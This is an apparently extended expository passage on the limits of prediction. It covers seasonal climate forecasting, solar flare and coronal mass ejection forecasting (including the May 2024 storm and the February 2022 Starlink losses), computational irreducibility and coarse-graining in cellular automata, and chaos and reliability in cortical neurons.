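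Suppose the temperature in some town typically differs from normal by 4 degrees on any one day, and temperatures five days apart are nearly independent. A 90-day season then contains about 18 independent values, and its average typically differs from normal by 4/√18, or about 0.9 degrees. An influence that warms the whole season by 1 degree is hard to notice on a single day, but it is about as large as the random variation in the seasonal average. A forecaster who can predict that influence can say a warm season is more likely without knowing the weather on any day in it.

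El Niño is the best-known influence of this kind. The top two and a half metres of the sea store about as much heat per degree as all the air above them, so a warm patch hundreds of metres deep in the Pacific lasts for months. The warm patch shifts where tropical storms form, which changes winds and rainfall far away. Forecasters can often predict El Niño several months ahead by measuring the heat below the surface. But it only changes the odds of what a region's season will be like, because the random part of the seasonal average remains.

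Climate forecasts depend even less on the starting state. If the Earth gains an extra F watts of heat per square metre, a very simple model of its average temperature is

C dT/dt = F − κT

where T is the warming, C the heat capacity of the climate system, and κ the extra heat that each square metre loses to space per degree of warming. For a constant F, the solution is

T(t) = T₀ e^(−κt/C) + (F/κ)(1 − e^(−κt/C))

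The effect of the starting temperature T₀ fades, as the effect of the starting state does in the tides, and the warming settles at F/κ. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air gives an F of about 4 watts per square metre, so the eventual warming is about 3 degrees if κ is 1.3 and 4 degrees if κ is 1.0. Measuring today's weather would not show which value of κ is right. κ is uncertain mostly because of how clouds respond to warming, and the future value of F depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit.

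Climate forecasts therefore go wrong mainly when the model's rules are wrong. Palmer argues that many climate models still represent clouds and other small-scale processes with deterministic formulas, and that this contributes to their long-term errors. Networks trained on past weather have the added problem that weather statistics change as the climate warms. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to simplified data-driven models that failed to reproduce the response to a changed forcing when their training data omitted some variables. A network that forecasts next week's weather accurately can therefore still be wrong about the effect of doubled carbon dioxide.

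## Space weather: storms from the Sun

Space weather is the changing flow of radiation, gas and magnetic fields from the Sun, and its effects near the Earth. Unlike weather forecasters, who have instruments all around the atmosphere, space weather forecasters see mainly one side of the Sun and have only a handful of spacecraft monitoring the 150 million kilometres between it and the Earth. How far ahead they can forecast a storm depends on how much of its journey they have observed.

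### From a sunspot to a storm on Earth

Sunspots are dark patches where strong magnetic fields break through the Sun's surface. The field above a group of spots can store energy for days, then release it suddenly. Some of that energy leaves as a flare, a burst of X-rays and other light that reaches the Earth in about eight minutes. Astronomers grade flares by the peak strength of their X-rays, and the two strongest grades are M and X. An X flare is at least ten times as strong as the weakest M flare, and flares of either grade can disrupt radio on the sunlit side of the Earth.

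The eruption may also throw out a coronal mass ejection, a huge cloud of magnetised gas. The cloud travels through the solar wind, a thin gas that constantly streams from the Sun, and typically takes one to five days to reach the Earth, according to Social Metwork's *(Some) Space Weather Forecasts are Less Certain during Solar Minimum*. If the cloud's magnetic field points south, opposite to the Earth's, the two fields connect and energy pours into the space around the Earth, causing a geomagnetic storm. The storm heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows satellites, and the changing magnetic field drives unwanted currents through power lines.

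| Stage | What scientists measure | What they model | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flare | Size, shape and magnetic field of sunspot groups | Probability of a flare | One to three days |
| Cloud leaving the Sun | Speed, direction and width, from images | Its journey through the solar wind | One to five days, with an error of about half a day |
| Cloud close to the Earth | Magnetic field, speed and density | Strength of the storm | 10 to 60 minutes |
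| Upper atmosphere | Drag on satellites, air density | Air density along an orbit | Up to two days, if the solar wind forecast is right |

### Flare forecasts and simple baselines

A flare's X-rays reach Earth as soon as the flare is visible, so a useful warning has to come before it starts. The US Space Weather Prediction Center, part of NOAA, publishes the probabilities of at least one M flare and of at least one X flare on each of the next three days. Its forecasters classify each sunspot group by its appearance, look up how often groups of that class have flared, and adjust the result using their judgement.

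In *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, Camporeale and Berger (2025) compared the center's forecasts with much simpler methods over 9,828 days. The simplest, persistence, predicts that tomorrow will be like today. Another, a form of climatology, looks up how often flares occurred on past days with a similar sunspot number and a similar run of flare-free days. They also fitted two basic statistical models to the same two numbers, and averaged the baselines into a combined forecast.

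Camporeale and Berger counted every forecast probability of 50 per cent or more as a yes and anything lower as a no. One day ahead, the official forecast caught 53 per cent of the days with M flares, and persistence caught 57 per cent. For X flares, the official forecast caught 8 per cent of the days and persistence caught 21 per cent. They conclude that the official forecasts are no better than methods that take no effort.

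The 50 per cent threshold makes the official forecast look worse than it is. X flares occurred on only 2.6 per cent of days, so even an excellent forecast would rarely give one a probability above 50 per cent. The Brier score is a fairer measure because it uses the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a flare, 0 for none), so lower is better. For M flares one day ahead, the official forecast scored 0.11, the combined baseline 0.12, climatology 0.13 and persistence 0.18. The official forecast was also the best at giving flare days higher probabilities than quiet days, by a small margin for M flares and a larger one for X flares.

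Camporeale and Berger compared the official probabilities with what happened and found the one-day M forecasts generally well calibrated. The three-day forecasts were overconfident, with flares on only about 60 per cent of the days given an 80 per cent chance. They also criticise the official probabilities as badly calibrated partly because the threshold for predicting an M flare that maximises the true skill statistic is 20 per cent instead of about 50. This statistic is the share of flare days caught minus the share of quiet days with a false alarm. For a well-calibrated forecast, it is highest when the threshold equals the overall frequency of flares, because a larger share of flare days than of quiet days gets a probability above that level. M flares occurred on 20.6 per cent of days, so a threshold of 20 per cent is a sign of good calibration.

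They recommend that forecasters adopt modern machine learning, but warn that many studies of it report impressive skill scores and leave out the false alarms. A method that catches 90 per cent of the days with X flares and gives a false alarm on 10 per cent of the others has a high true skill statistic, 0.8, but about four out of five of its alarms would be wrong. In 1,000 days, it would catch about 23 of the 26 days with X flares and give about 97 false alarms.

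*Artificial Intelligence Could Have Predicted All Space Weather Events* (2025) makes a strong claim in its title about the great storm of May 2024. Success on one storm, chosen afterwards because it was extreme, cannot show how often the method would raise a false alarm in an ordinary month. A convincing test would have to cover years of quiet and active days, as Camporeale and Berger's does, and compare the method with the baselines they used.

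### When the cloud will arrive

Once a cloud has left the Sun, forecasters measure it with a coronagraph, a telescope that blocks out the Sun's bright disc, and calculate how long it will take to reach the Earth.

One of the simplest methods treats the solar wind as a source of drag. A cloud that is faster than the wind slows down, and a slower one speeds up. If v is the cloud's speed, w the speed of the wind and γ the strength of the drag, then

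dv/dt = −γ(v − w)|v − w|

For a cloud that starts at a speed v₀ faster than the wind, the distance it covers in a time t is

s = wt + (1/γ) ln[1 + γ(v₀ − w)t]

*Forecasting the Arrival Time of Coronal Mass Ejections* (Riley, Mays and colleagues, 2018) gives typical values of 450 kilometres per second for the wind speed w and 2 × 10⁻⁸ per kilometre for the drag parameter γ. With these values, a cloud moving at 1,000 kilometres per second at 20 solar radii from the Sun's centre reaches the Earth's distance about 50 hours later. If its true speed at that point is 1,100 kilometres per second, it arrives about two and a half hours earlier. If the wind is 100 kilometres per second slower than assumed, the cloud arrives about six hours later, and if γ is twice the assumed value, it arrives about seven hours later.

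Unlike errors in pinball, none of these errors grows exponentially. By the time the two clouds in this example arrive, drag has reduced the difference between their speeds from 100 to about 17 kilometres per second. The forecast is still off by hours because the model's inputs are poor. A cloud heading for the Earth moves almost straight towards the cameras near the Earth, so its speed and width are hard to measure, and few instruments sample the solar wind ahead of it.

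NASA's Community Coordinated Modeling Center (CCMC) runs a public scoreboard where teams submit forecasts before a cloud arrives. Riley and colleagues found that the best of the regular entrants missed by 13 hours on average, and that the forecasts did not improve between 2013 and 2018. Kay, Palmerio and colleagues extended the comparison to the end of 2023 in *Updating Measures of CME Arrival Time Errors*. Across 1,702 predictions, the average error was 13.2 hours, and the most frequently used models had improved only slightly. Predicted arrival times tended to be too late for fast clouds and too early for slow ones.

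*Earth-affecting Solar Transients* (2020) gives a lower figure of 9.8 hours, the average of the errors reported in many separate studies. These studies did not test their methods consistently, so the scoreboard is better evidence of how accurate a forecast will be in practice.

Forecasts of the same event can differ by many hours, as they did for a cloud that arrived at 15:34 Universal Time on 26 October 2024. According to CCMC's *CME Scoreboard* (2024), the UK Met Office gave it a 20 per cent chance of hitting the Earth and predicted an arrival at 07:00, more than eight hours too early. Another forecast was 16.5 hours too early, while a third, submitted 50 hours ahead, was only 17 minutes too late. Nobody could have known in advance which forecast would be the most accurate. *Benchmarking CME Arrival Time and Impact* (2018) found that the average of all the forecasts on the scoreboard generally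 did as well as the individual models or slightly better.

A solar wind model starts from a map of the magnetic field over the Sun's whole surface. Observatories on Earth can see only one side at a time, so they build the map from about a month of images as the Sun rotates, and the data for the far side are out of date. Mays, MacNeice and colleagues (2025), in *NASA/NOAA MOU Annex Final Report*, tested newer maps in 1,292 simulations of 38 past events. Replacing a single map with a regularly updated series reduced the error in predicted arrival times by less than an hour.

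They also tried a model that estimates how the magnetic field on the Sun's far side has changed since it was last observed. For the five events with the most reliable magnetic data, this model and the updated maps together reduced the error by 5.8 hours. But the uncertainty was around eight hours, so five events are too few to show that the improvement is real.

### Why the magnetic field comes as a surprise

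A cloud that arrives exactly when forecast may still do little harm. If its magnetic field points north, it does not connect easily with the Earth's field, and most of its energy passes by. Forecasting how much of the field will point south is called the Bz problem, after the symbol for the north–south part of the field.

Images of a cloud show where its gas is, but not which way its magnetic field points. Scientists can estimate the direction from the shape of the loops and bright ribbons that the eruption leaves on the Sun, but the cloud may change on its way to Earth, particularly if it collides with another cloud. The standard model at several national forecasting centres doesn't predict the field's direction. Kay and colleagues explain that it inserts each cloud into the solar wind as a pulse of gas without a magnetic field of its own, which makes the calculation fast enough for daily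 use.

Forecasters therefore have to wait until the cloud reaches spacecraft near L1, a point about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth where an object can keep pace with it around the Sun. These spacecraft measure the field directly and radio the result back within minutes. A cloud moving at 710 kilometres per second then takes 35 minutes to reach the Earth. The warning time ranges from 10 to 60 minutes, according to *First observations of a geomagnetic superstorm with a sub-L1 monitor* (Weiler, Möstl and colleagues, 2024).

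After that measurement, forecasting the strength of the storm is much easier. Scientists measure it with the Dst index, which tracks how far the magnetic field at the ground falls below its usual value, in nanoteslas. A Dst below −50 is a moderate storm, and one below −250 is a superstorm. In outline, a simple formula from 1975 is

dD/dt = Q − D/τ

where D is the Dst index, Q is the driving by the solar wind, which is strongly negative when the field points south, and τ is a recovery time of several hours. Like the tide, D depends mostly on the forcing, and the effect of its starting value fades. Weiler and colleagues report that a later and more detailed formula, fitted to eight years of data, matches the index with a typical error of about 7 nanoteslas.

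### The storm of May 2024

In early May 2024, a large and complicated sunspot group produced a series of strong flares. Weiler and colleagues traced the storm that followed to five clouds, four from this group and one from elsewhere on the Sun. The first cloud reached L1 at 16:36 Universal Time on 10 May. Dst fell to −412 nanoteslas, which made the geomagnetic storm the strongest since 2003.

The Met Office forecast an arrival at 20:00, only 3.4 hours later than the actual arrival. CCMC lists this forecast as submitted on 8 May, 46 hours ahead, but the forecaster's note mentions a flare that peaked on the morning of 9 May, so at least the final version must have been written no more than 31 hours before the arrival. Weiler and colleagues' own simulation predicted the first cloud's arrival to within about two minutes, but its stated uncertainty was seven hours either way, so the close match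 was largely luck.

By chance, NASA's STEREO-A spacecraft was closer to the Sun than L1 and only 12.6 degrees to one side of the Earth. The shock at the front of the clouds passed it 2.57 hours before reaching L1. Weiler and colleagues later put the spacecraft's live data into a storm formula, using only what forecasters could have known at the time. The predicted peak of the storm, on an index similar to Dst, was 8 per cent too weak. For this storm at least, measuring the field earlier would have given more than two extra hours of warning with little loss of accuracy.

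The storm disrupted satellite navigation and forced airlines to reroute flights, but caused no major damage or unplanned power cuts. Grid operators in New Zealand and the United States acted to limit the currents in their lines. *Estimating early coronal mass ejection propagation direction with DIRECD* (2024) reports that about 5,000 spacecraft had to adjust their altitude.

*Loss of 12 Starlink Satellites* (2024) describes twelve satellites whose orbits fell sharply after the geomagnetic storm of 10 May. Ten had begun to sink faster around 25 April, probably because extra ultraviolet light and X-rays from the Sun had thickened the upper atmosphere. A forecast that covered only geomagnetic storms would have missed the earlier change.

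### How a minor storm destroyed 38 satellites

On 3 February 2022 SpaceX launched 49 Starlink internet satellites, and a geomagnetic storm caused 38 of them to fall back into the atmosphere. The storm's Dst was only about −66 nanoteslas, roughly a sixth of the May 2024 value.

SpaceX had released the satellites into an orbit whose lowest point was about 210 kilometres up. The company chose such a low orbit so that air drag would quickly remove any satellite that failed its first checks, according to its statement in SpaceRef's *Geomagnetic Storm and Recently Deployed Starlink Satellites* (2022). Working satellites were supposed to climb higher under their own power. SpaceNews reported the company as saying that the storm raised drag by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier launches. Drag is proportional to air density, and the satellites had little margin for an increase.

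The storm was expected. *The Solar Cause of the 2022 February 3 Geomagnetic Storm* (2023) traces it to a cloud that left the Sun late on 29 January, and reports that the storm was already fading when SpaceX launched. A second moderate storm followed on 4 February. SpaceX needed to know the air density at 210 kilometres, and a general warning of a minor storm gave little indication of it. For this reason, Fang and Kubaryk (2022), in *Space Weather Environment During the SpaceX Starlink Satellite Loss in February 2022*, call for alerts based on forecasts of air density.

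NOAA's physics-based model of the upper atmosphere produces two-day forecasts every six hours. Slides published by Secure World Foundation (2022) show that it gave a much higher atmospheric density during the event than the model Starlink used. But NOAA's simulations also need the speed, density and magnetic field of the solar wind. Reproducing the atmospheric density from measured solar wind values is easier than forecasting it two days ahead, when nobody knows which way the magnetic field will point.

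Researchers still disagree about how the satellites were lost. *The Possible Cause of the 40 SpaceX Starlink Satellite Losses* (2022) found that air density at about 500 kilometres rose by about 50 per cent on the day side and at least doubled on the night side, and attributes the increase to electric fields that moved charged gas up and down. *NORAD Tracking of the February 2022 Starlink Satellites* (2023) suggests that 32 satellites may have been lost almost immediately, which gradual drag would not easily explain. According to CIRES, a research institute that took part in the study by NOAA and SpaceX, that study used data from the satellites and supports the drag explanation.

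### Predicting what an eclipse will show

The Sun's magnetic field also shapes the corona, the Sun's faint outer atmosphere, which is visible during a total eclipse. Astronomers know centuries ahead when an eclipse will occur, so scientists can publish a predicted picture of the corona beforehand and compare it with photographs.

Predictive Science, a company in San Diego, models the Sun's corona from maps of the surface magnetic field. For the eclipse of 8 April 2024, it ran a continuously updated simulation that covered 32 days of solar activity, according to *Assessing the impact of background subtraction on a dust-free corona* (2026). SciTechDaily reported that the model correctly predicted several long streamers but placed them slightly wrong. The likely cause was new activity on the far side of the Sun, and the match improved once the model included it.

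A European team started its own prediction of the 2024 corona 18 days ahead, with a model called COCONUT. The predicted shape changed little in the first nine days and more as the eclipse approached. *Total solar eclipse 2024 modelling with COCONUT* (2025) explains that the early magnetic maps did not yet contain up-to-date observations of the surface as it would be on the day, so the early stability was not a sign that the prediction was reliable.

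Longer forecasts may be possible when the Sun is quieter. In *Solar Surface Magnetic Field Simulation Enabled Prediction of the Large-Scale Coronal Structure*, Nandy and Bhowmik (2017) reported that their prediction agreed well with the corona seen in August 2017. They argued that the corona's large features change slowly enough to forecast at least a month ahead, though they thought this might depend on the phase of the solar cycle.

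ESA (2026) used almost no calculation to predict how the Sun's corona would look during the eclipse of 12 August 2026. Its Proba-3 mission photographed the inner corona on 30 July, and ESA flipped the picture from left to right. Seen from the Earth, the Sun turns halfway round in about two weeks, so features at its left edge on 30 July would be near its right edge during the eclipse. The method works only if the corona hardly changes in the meantime, so it provides a useful baseline for the supercomputer models.

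Predictive Science again ran a continuously updated model, this time with data on the Sun's far side from ESA's Solar Orbiter (*Live Coronal Prediction*, 2026). NASA (2026) placed the version from the morning of the eclipse next to a composite photograph taken near León. IAC, the astrophysics institute of the Canary Islands, laid a photograph from Palencia over a forecast made a few hours earlier. Neither scored the match numerically, and NASA said that scientists would analyse the observations over the following months. A prediction made on the same morning mainly tests how well the model predicts the corona's shape from a magnetic map, and is much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted that shape weeks earlier.

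### The 11-year solar cycle

The number of sunspots rises and falls over about 11 years, so it is easy to predict that the Sun will be more active in some years than in others. But the height of each peak varies widely.

In 2019 an international panel of experts forecast that the current solar cycle, number 25, would peak between 2023 and 2026 with a smoothed sunspot number of 95 to 130 (*North-South Asymmetry in Solar Activity and Solar Cycle Prediction, V*, 2021). The panel's central forecast was 114.6 ± 10 in July 2025 (*On the Strength and Duration of Solar Cycle 25*, 2022). The smoothed number peaked at about 160 in October 2024. This was only nine months earlier than the central forecast, but about 40 per cent higher, an error more than four times the panel's stated uncertainty.

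Other forecasters had expected a stronger cycle. *Solar cycle 25 prediction using length-to-amplitude relations* (2022) predicted a peak of 181 ± 46 in early 2024, based on two patterns in past cycles. Cycles that rise quickly tend to peak higher, and the length of one cycle is related to the height of the next. The observed height and date were both within the stated uncertainty, but the range for the height, 135 to 227, included both modest and very strong cycles.

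One successful forecast also proves little when so many people make forecasts. *Progress in Solar Cycle Predictions* (2020) found that published forecasts for cycle 25 still varied widely, averaging 134 with a typical spread of 39. The actual peak of 160 was well within that spread, so the panel's mistake was partly to claim too much precision.

### Missing measurements or unstable dynamics

Missing measurements explain most of the uncertainty about when a cloud will arrive and which way its magnetic field will point. Drag tends to reduce errors in the cloud's speed. Data from STEREO-A gave a good forecast of the May 2024 storm hours before the spacecraft at L1 could, but making such early forecasts regularly would require more spacecraft. A spacecraft closer to the Sun than L1 normally orbits faster than the Earth and drifts out of line with it. Weiler and colleagues say it should stay within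 about 15 degrees to be likely to meet the same cloud as the Earth. Collisions between clouds could make the field hard to predict even with better measurements near the Sun.

For flares, the dynamics may be the greater obstacle. Telescopes continuously observe the sunspots on the Sun's near side, and scientists can estimate the magnetic energy available. On 8 May 2024, the large sunspot group held about 10³³ ergs, according to Weiler and colleagues, ten times what Camporeale and Berger give as the upper end of a solar eruption's energy. From this estimate, scientists could tell that the group could produce large flares, but not on which day. A small disturbance may determine when a stressed magnetic field gives way. The warning signs may also be in the corona, where the field is much harder to measure than at the surface, so the poor record of flare forecasts does not by itself show that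 flares are chaotic.

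## Cellular automata: rules that must be run and rules that can be averaged

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow one known rule, and a computer can store its starting state exactly. Predicting it therefore doesn't involve the missing measurements of solar forecasting or the growing errors of weather forecasting. Some automata may still be unpredictable in practice because no calculation reaches the answer faster than running the rule step by step.

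The simplest kind, an elementary cellular automaton, is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its present value and the values of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who studied them in the 1980s, numbered each rule by reading its outputs as a binary number. Rule 30 has the outputs 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

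| Cell and its neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the middle cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the first row contains a single 1. The cell to its left is in the middle of the pattern 001, so it becomes 1. The original cell is in the middle of 010 and stays 1, and the cell to its right is in the middle of 100 and becomes 1. All other cells are in the middle of 000 and stay 0. Applying the rule three more times gives five rows in all.

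| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

The left side of the pattern is fairly regular, but the middle column, which starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, looks random. Wolfram reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) that this column does not start repeating in its first billion steps.

### Computational irreducibility

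Rule 150 is almost the same as rule 30, but it has a shortcut. It makes a cell 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1. Rule 30 does the same, except that it gives the opposite output when the cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 1. If rule 150 also starts from a single 1, there is a simple formula for the column next to the middle one. The cell in row n is 1 if n, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros. One million ends in six zeros in binary, so we can tell that the cell in the millionth row is 0 without computing the rows above it.

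Nobody has found a shortcut like this for rule 30. Wolfram calls a process with no shortcut computationally irreducible. He suspects that rule 30 is irreducible, along with most automata that look complex and many systems in nature. In 2019 he offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the middle column. One was whether finding its nth cell always takes work at least proportional to n. Proving this would mean ruling out every faster program, and Wolfram notes that very few proofs of this kind exist.

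Computational irreducibility is also hard to define precisely. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) call a process irreducible if every method of computing its result has to follow approximately the same path as the process. Requiring exactly the same states would be too strict, they argue, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of each row of the automaton and correct only the last one, which would avoid the automaton's actual states without saving any work.

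The definition of irreducibility must also allow small savings. A program can print any single answer at once if it already contains that answer, and a better-designed machine can often run several times faster. Irreducibility is therefore a claim about how the work grows as n increases.

An irreducible process does not have to be random. A typical random string of a million digits has no description much shorter than itself. The rule and the starting row are a very short description of the first million digits of rule 30's middle column, but generating the digits from them takes a lot of computation.

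### What undecidability proves

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts, so the method would be wrong about that program. A problem that no single method can solve in every case is called undecidable.

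This limit applies to some cellular automata because they can work as computers. Around 2000, Matthew Cook published a proof that rule 110 is universal, as Coleman recounts in an undergraduate project on elementary automata. It can carry out any computation if someone encodes the program and its data in the starting row. The encoding can be arranged so that a particular pattern appears if the program stops. A method that could always determine whether this pattern would appear could also determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

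The proof rules out only a method that can predict what rule 110 will do over an unlimited future from every starting row. Anyone who wants to know its next million steps can run it for a million steps. Some rows are also easy to predict. A row of 0s, for example, stays a row of 0s for ever. Wolfram notes that universality doesn't determine what happens from one particular starting row, or how long a particular result takes to compute.

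Zwirn and Delahaye prove that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, cannot be sped up by more than a factor of about (log n)² across all the programs it runs. Their proof uses problems that can be solved in about n²(log n)² steps but not in n² steps. A universal machine can run the programs for these problems with only a small slowdown, so a much faster universal machine would solve some of them in fewer steps than they require. Individual programs may still have large shortcuts. The exact factor also does not carry over to rule 110, which needs extra steps because it imitates other computers indirectly.

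Rule 110 has been proved universal, so some questions about its unlimited future are undecidable. It is still a conjecture that rule 30 has no shortcut, that most complex-looking automata have none, and that irreducible processes are common in nature.

### Replacing blocks of cells with single cells

It might still be possible to predict an irreducible process in less detail without running every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, tested this on all 256 elementary rules. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with one coarse cell. They searched for a simpler rule that would predict the coarse cells directly, with each coarse step covering N original steps.

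Let P be the function that turns a block into a coarse cell. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three neighbouring blocks, write A^N(x₁, x₂, x₃) for what the middle block becomes after N steps of the original rule. The coarse rule B has to satisfy

P(A^N(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = B(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

for every possible choice of the three blocks. In other words, averaging first and then running the coarse rule must give the same result as running the original rule and then averaging. Suppose two rows have the same coarse cells now but different ones N steps later. No coarse rule could be right about both, so the researcher has to try another P or another block size.

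Rule 146, for example, makes a cell 1 after the patterns 111, 100 and 001, and 0 otherwise, and its behaviour looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and replaced each block with one coarse cell, which was 1 if the block was 111 and 0 otherwise. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, which makes a cell 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. The table shows this for one row, with 0s on either side at the start.

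| Step of rule 146 | Cells in blocks of three | Coarse cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010 111 111 111 001 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 100 011 111 110 110 | |
| 2 | 010 101 111 100 000 | |
| 3 | 000 000 111 010 000 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

Applying rule 128 once to the coarse cells 0 1 1 1 0 also gives 0 0 1 0 0. The two results always match because only 11111 can produce 111 in one step. For the first output to be 1, the first three cells must be 111, 100 or 001. If they are 100, the next cell has to be 1 to make the second output 1, but then the third output comes from 010 or 011 and is 0. If they are 001, the second output is 0 whatever the next cell is. If they are 111, the next two cells must also be 1. Three 1s in a row can therefore come only from five, which can come only from seven, which can come only from nine. So after three steps, the middle block is 111 exactly when all three blocks were 111 at the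 start.

Rule 128 also has a shortcut. A coarse cell is 1 after t coarse steps only if that cell and the t cells on each side were all 1 at the start. A forecaster can check this for any t without running either rule.

### What the coarse forecast discards

Treating seven different blocks as the same discards most of the information in the row. Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of lost information. Some differences between blocks soon stop affecting the pattern. Others strongly affect the individual cells but never change the coarse ones. Rule 146 has differences of the second kind. When Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced a single block that counted as 0 with a different block that also counted as 0, the change spread through the original cells without limit, but the coarse forecast stayed exactly right.

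However, the forecast gives very little information. If each cell starts as 0 or 1 at random, a coarse cell is 1 after three steps only if nine particular cells all started as 1, a 1 in 512 chance. After six steps, the chance is 1 in 32,768. Nearly every forecast is therefore 0, and it does not describe the random-looking pattern that continues inside the blocks.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of 240 of the 256 rules, sometimes by letting the coarse cells have more than two values. They failed with the other 16: rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their versions with left and right, or 0 and 1, swapped. Complexity alone does not explain the failures, because rule 154 and its swapped versions produce repeating or nested patterns. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether the cause was a lack of computing power or something deeper.

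There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to turn blocks of seven cells into single cells of two values, too many to try one by one. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, built up each candidate gradually and abandoned it as soon as it broke the consistency condition. This let them use a laptop to search all blocks of up to seven cells for coarse rules among the 256. They found 56 new pairs of rules in which one is a coarse version of the other, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none of these pairs included any of the 16 stubborn rules. They say there is still no mathematical method for proving that a rule has no coarse version at any block size.

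### When a coarse forecast is useful

Rule 110 is among the 240 successes, but its simplest coarse version carries almost no information. The pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of five cells, and set the coarse cell to 1 for 01010 and to 0 for everything else. After one coarse step, every coarse cell is 0 and stays 0. This forecast is always correct, but it reveals nothing about rule 110's computation. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, go too far when they say that rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable with the right coarse-graining. They compare it to the gas law, but the gas law predicts pressure, which is useful to know for many purposes.

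Rule 184, a model of traffic on a one-lane road, has a more useful coarse version. Each 1 is a car that moves right if the next space is empty and otherwise waits. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, divided the road into blocks of two spaces and counted the cars in each. A block with no cars is empty road, a block with one is mostly free-flowing traffic, and a block with two is part of a jam. These three values follow their own rule exactly, so the coarse version could be used to forecast jams without tracking individual cars.

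Israeli and Goldenfeld also looked for a better example among universal automata and found one with 14 possible values per cell. Its coarse version has four values and never changes, so it correctly predicts three kinds of lasting structure but leaves out the more complicated activity. The result depends partly on their choice to let a cell keep its value wherever the automaton's designers had left the output undefined.

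Israeli and Goldenfeld's argument that coarse versions are common has the same weakness. The rule for large blocks has an enormous output table, but it contains many regularities because every entry follows from the short table for single cells. From this and from numerical experiments, they conjecture that almost every automaton has a coarse version if the blocks are large enough. In one experiment, they looked for blocks that an automaton can never produce, and found that nearly all automata have at least one once the blocks are large enough. But each such block gives only the same kind of empty forecast as 01010 does for rule 110. In another experiment, they required half the blocks to count as 0 and half as 1, and still had a high success rate with highly regular rules. This is better evidence, but the rules were randomly generated, and even an equal split may not measure anything a forecaster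 wants to know.

*Complexity is Elusive* (Physical Review Focus, 2004) reports that Goldenfeld concluded computational irreducibility is the wrong way to measure complexity. Wolfram replied that the work was useful but not very surprising, and that the interesting question was when large-scale rules emerge. He had already written that irreducible systems can have pockets of reducibility. Both sides therefore agree that some coarse forecasts are possible, but neither has a general way to tell in advance whether a particular useful quantity can be forecast.

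A rule can be partly predictable even when a search finds no coarse version of it, because Israeli and Goldenfeld required the coarse rule to be exactly right every time. Rule 30 has no known coarse version, but 500,025,038 of the first billion cells in its middle column are 1s, which is about as close to half as a billion fair coin tosses would usually come. A forecaster can therefore expect about half of the next million cells to be 1s, although nobody has proved that the proportion approaches one half.

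## People: brains, life outcomes and crowds

Nobody knows the exact starting state of a person or the rules that determine what the person will do, as we do for rule 30. A brain has tens of billions of neurons, and what happens to a person also depends on relatives, employers and strangers. People are still very predictable in some ways. The accuracy of a forecast depends on whether its target is the exact activity of a brain, the course of one life, the success of a song or the average behaviour of thousands of people.

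### Chaos in the brain

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, they estimated that one extra spike in a neuron there causes about 28 more among the neurons it connects to. If a neuron connects to 1,500 others, its spike only has to raise each one's chance of firing by about two percentage points to have this effect.

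If each of the 28 spikes caused 28 more, the third round would contain about 22,000 spikes. This does not happen because some neurons inhibit others, which keeps total activity fairly steady. But inhibition does not restore the original pattern of spikes. London and colleagues concluded that the exact timing of spikes is too noisy to carry much information, and that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire.

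Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) used a detailed computer model of a piece of rat cortex in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, because nobody can run a living brain twice from the same state. Neurons release their chemical signals partly at random, and in the model this randomness made runs that started from the same state diverge rapidly and chaotically. Yet weak input like that from the senses could briefly overcome the chaos and make neurons fire at reliable times.

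Recordings from mice also show reliable responses. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, found that more than 70 per cent of the spikes they recorded came in brief windows just after a whisker touched something. The number of spikes per touch also varied less than it would if the cells fired at random. If a cell fires at random with an average of 0.3 spikes per touch, the variance of the count is also 0.3. Because a cell cannot fire a fraction of a spike, the lowest possible variance at that average is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The recorded responses often reached the minimum set by this limit. A strong outside influence can make a cell's response repeatable, as it does with the tide.

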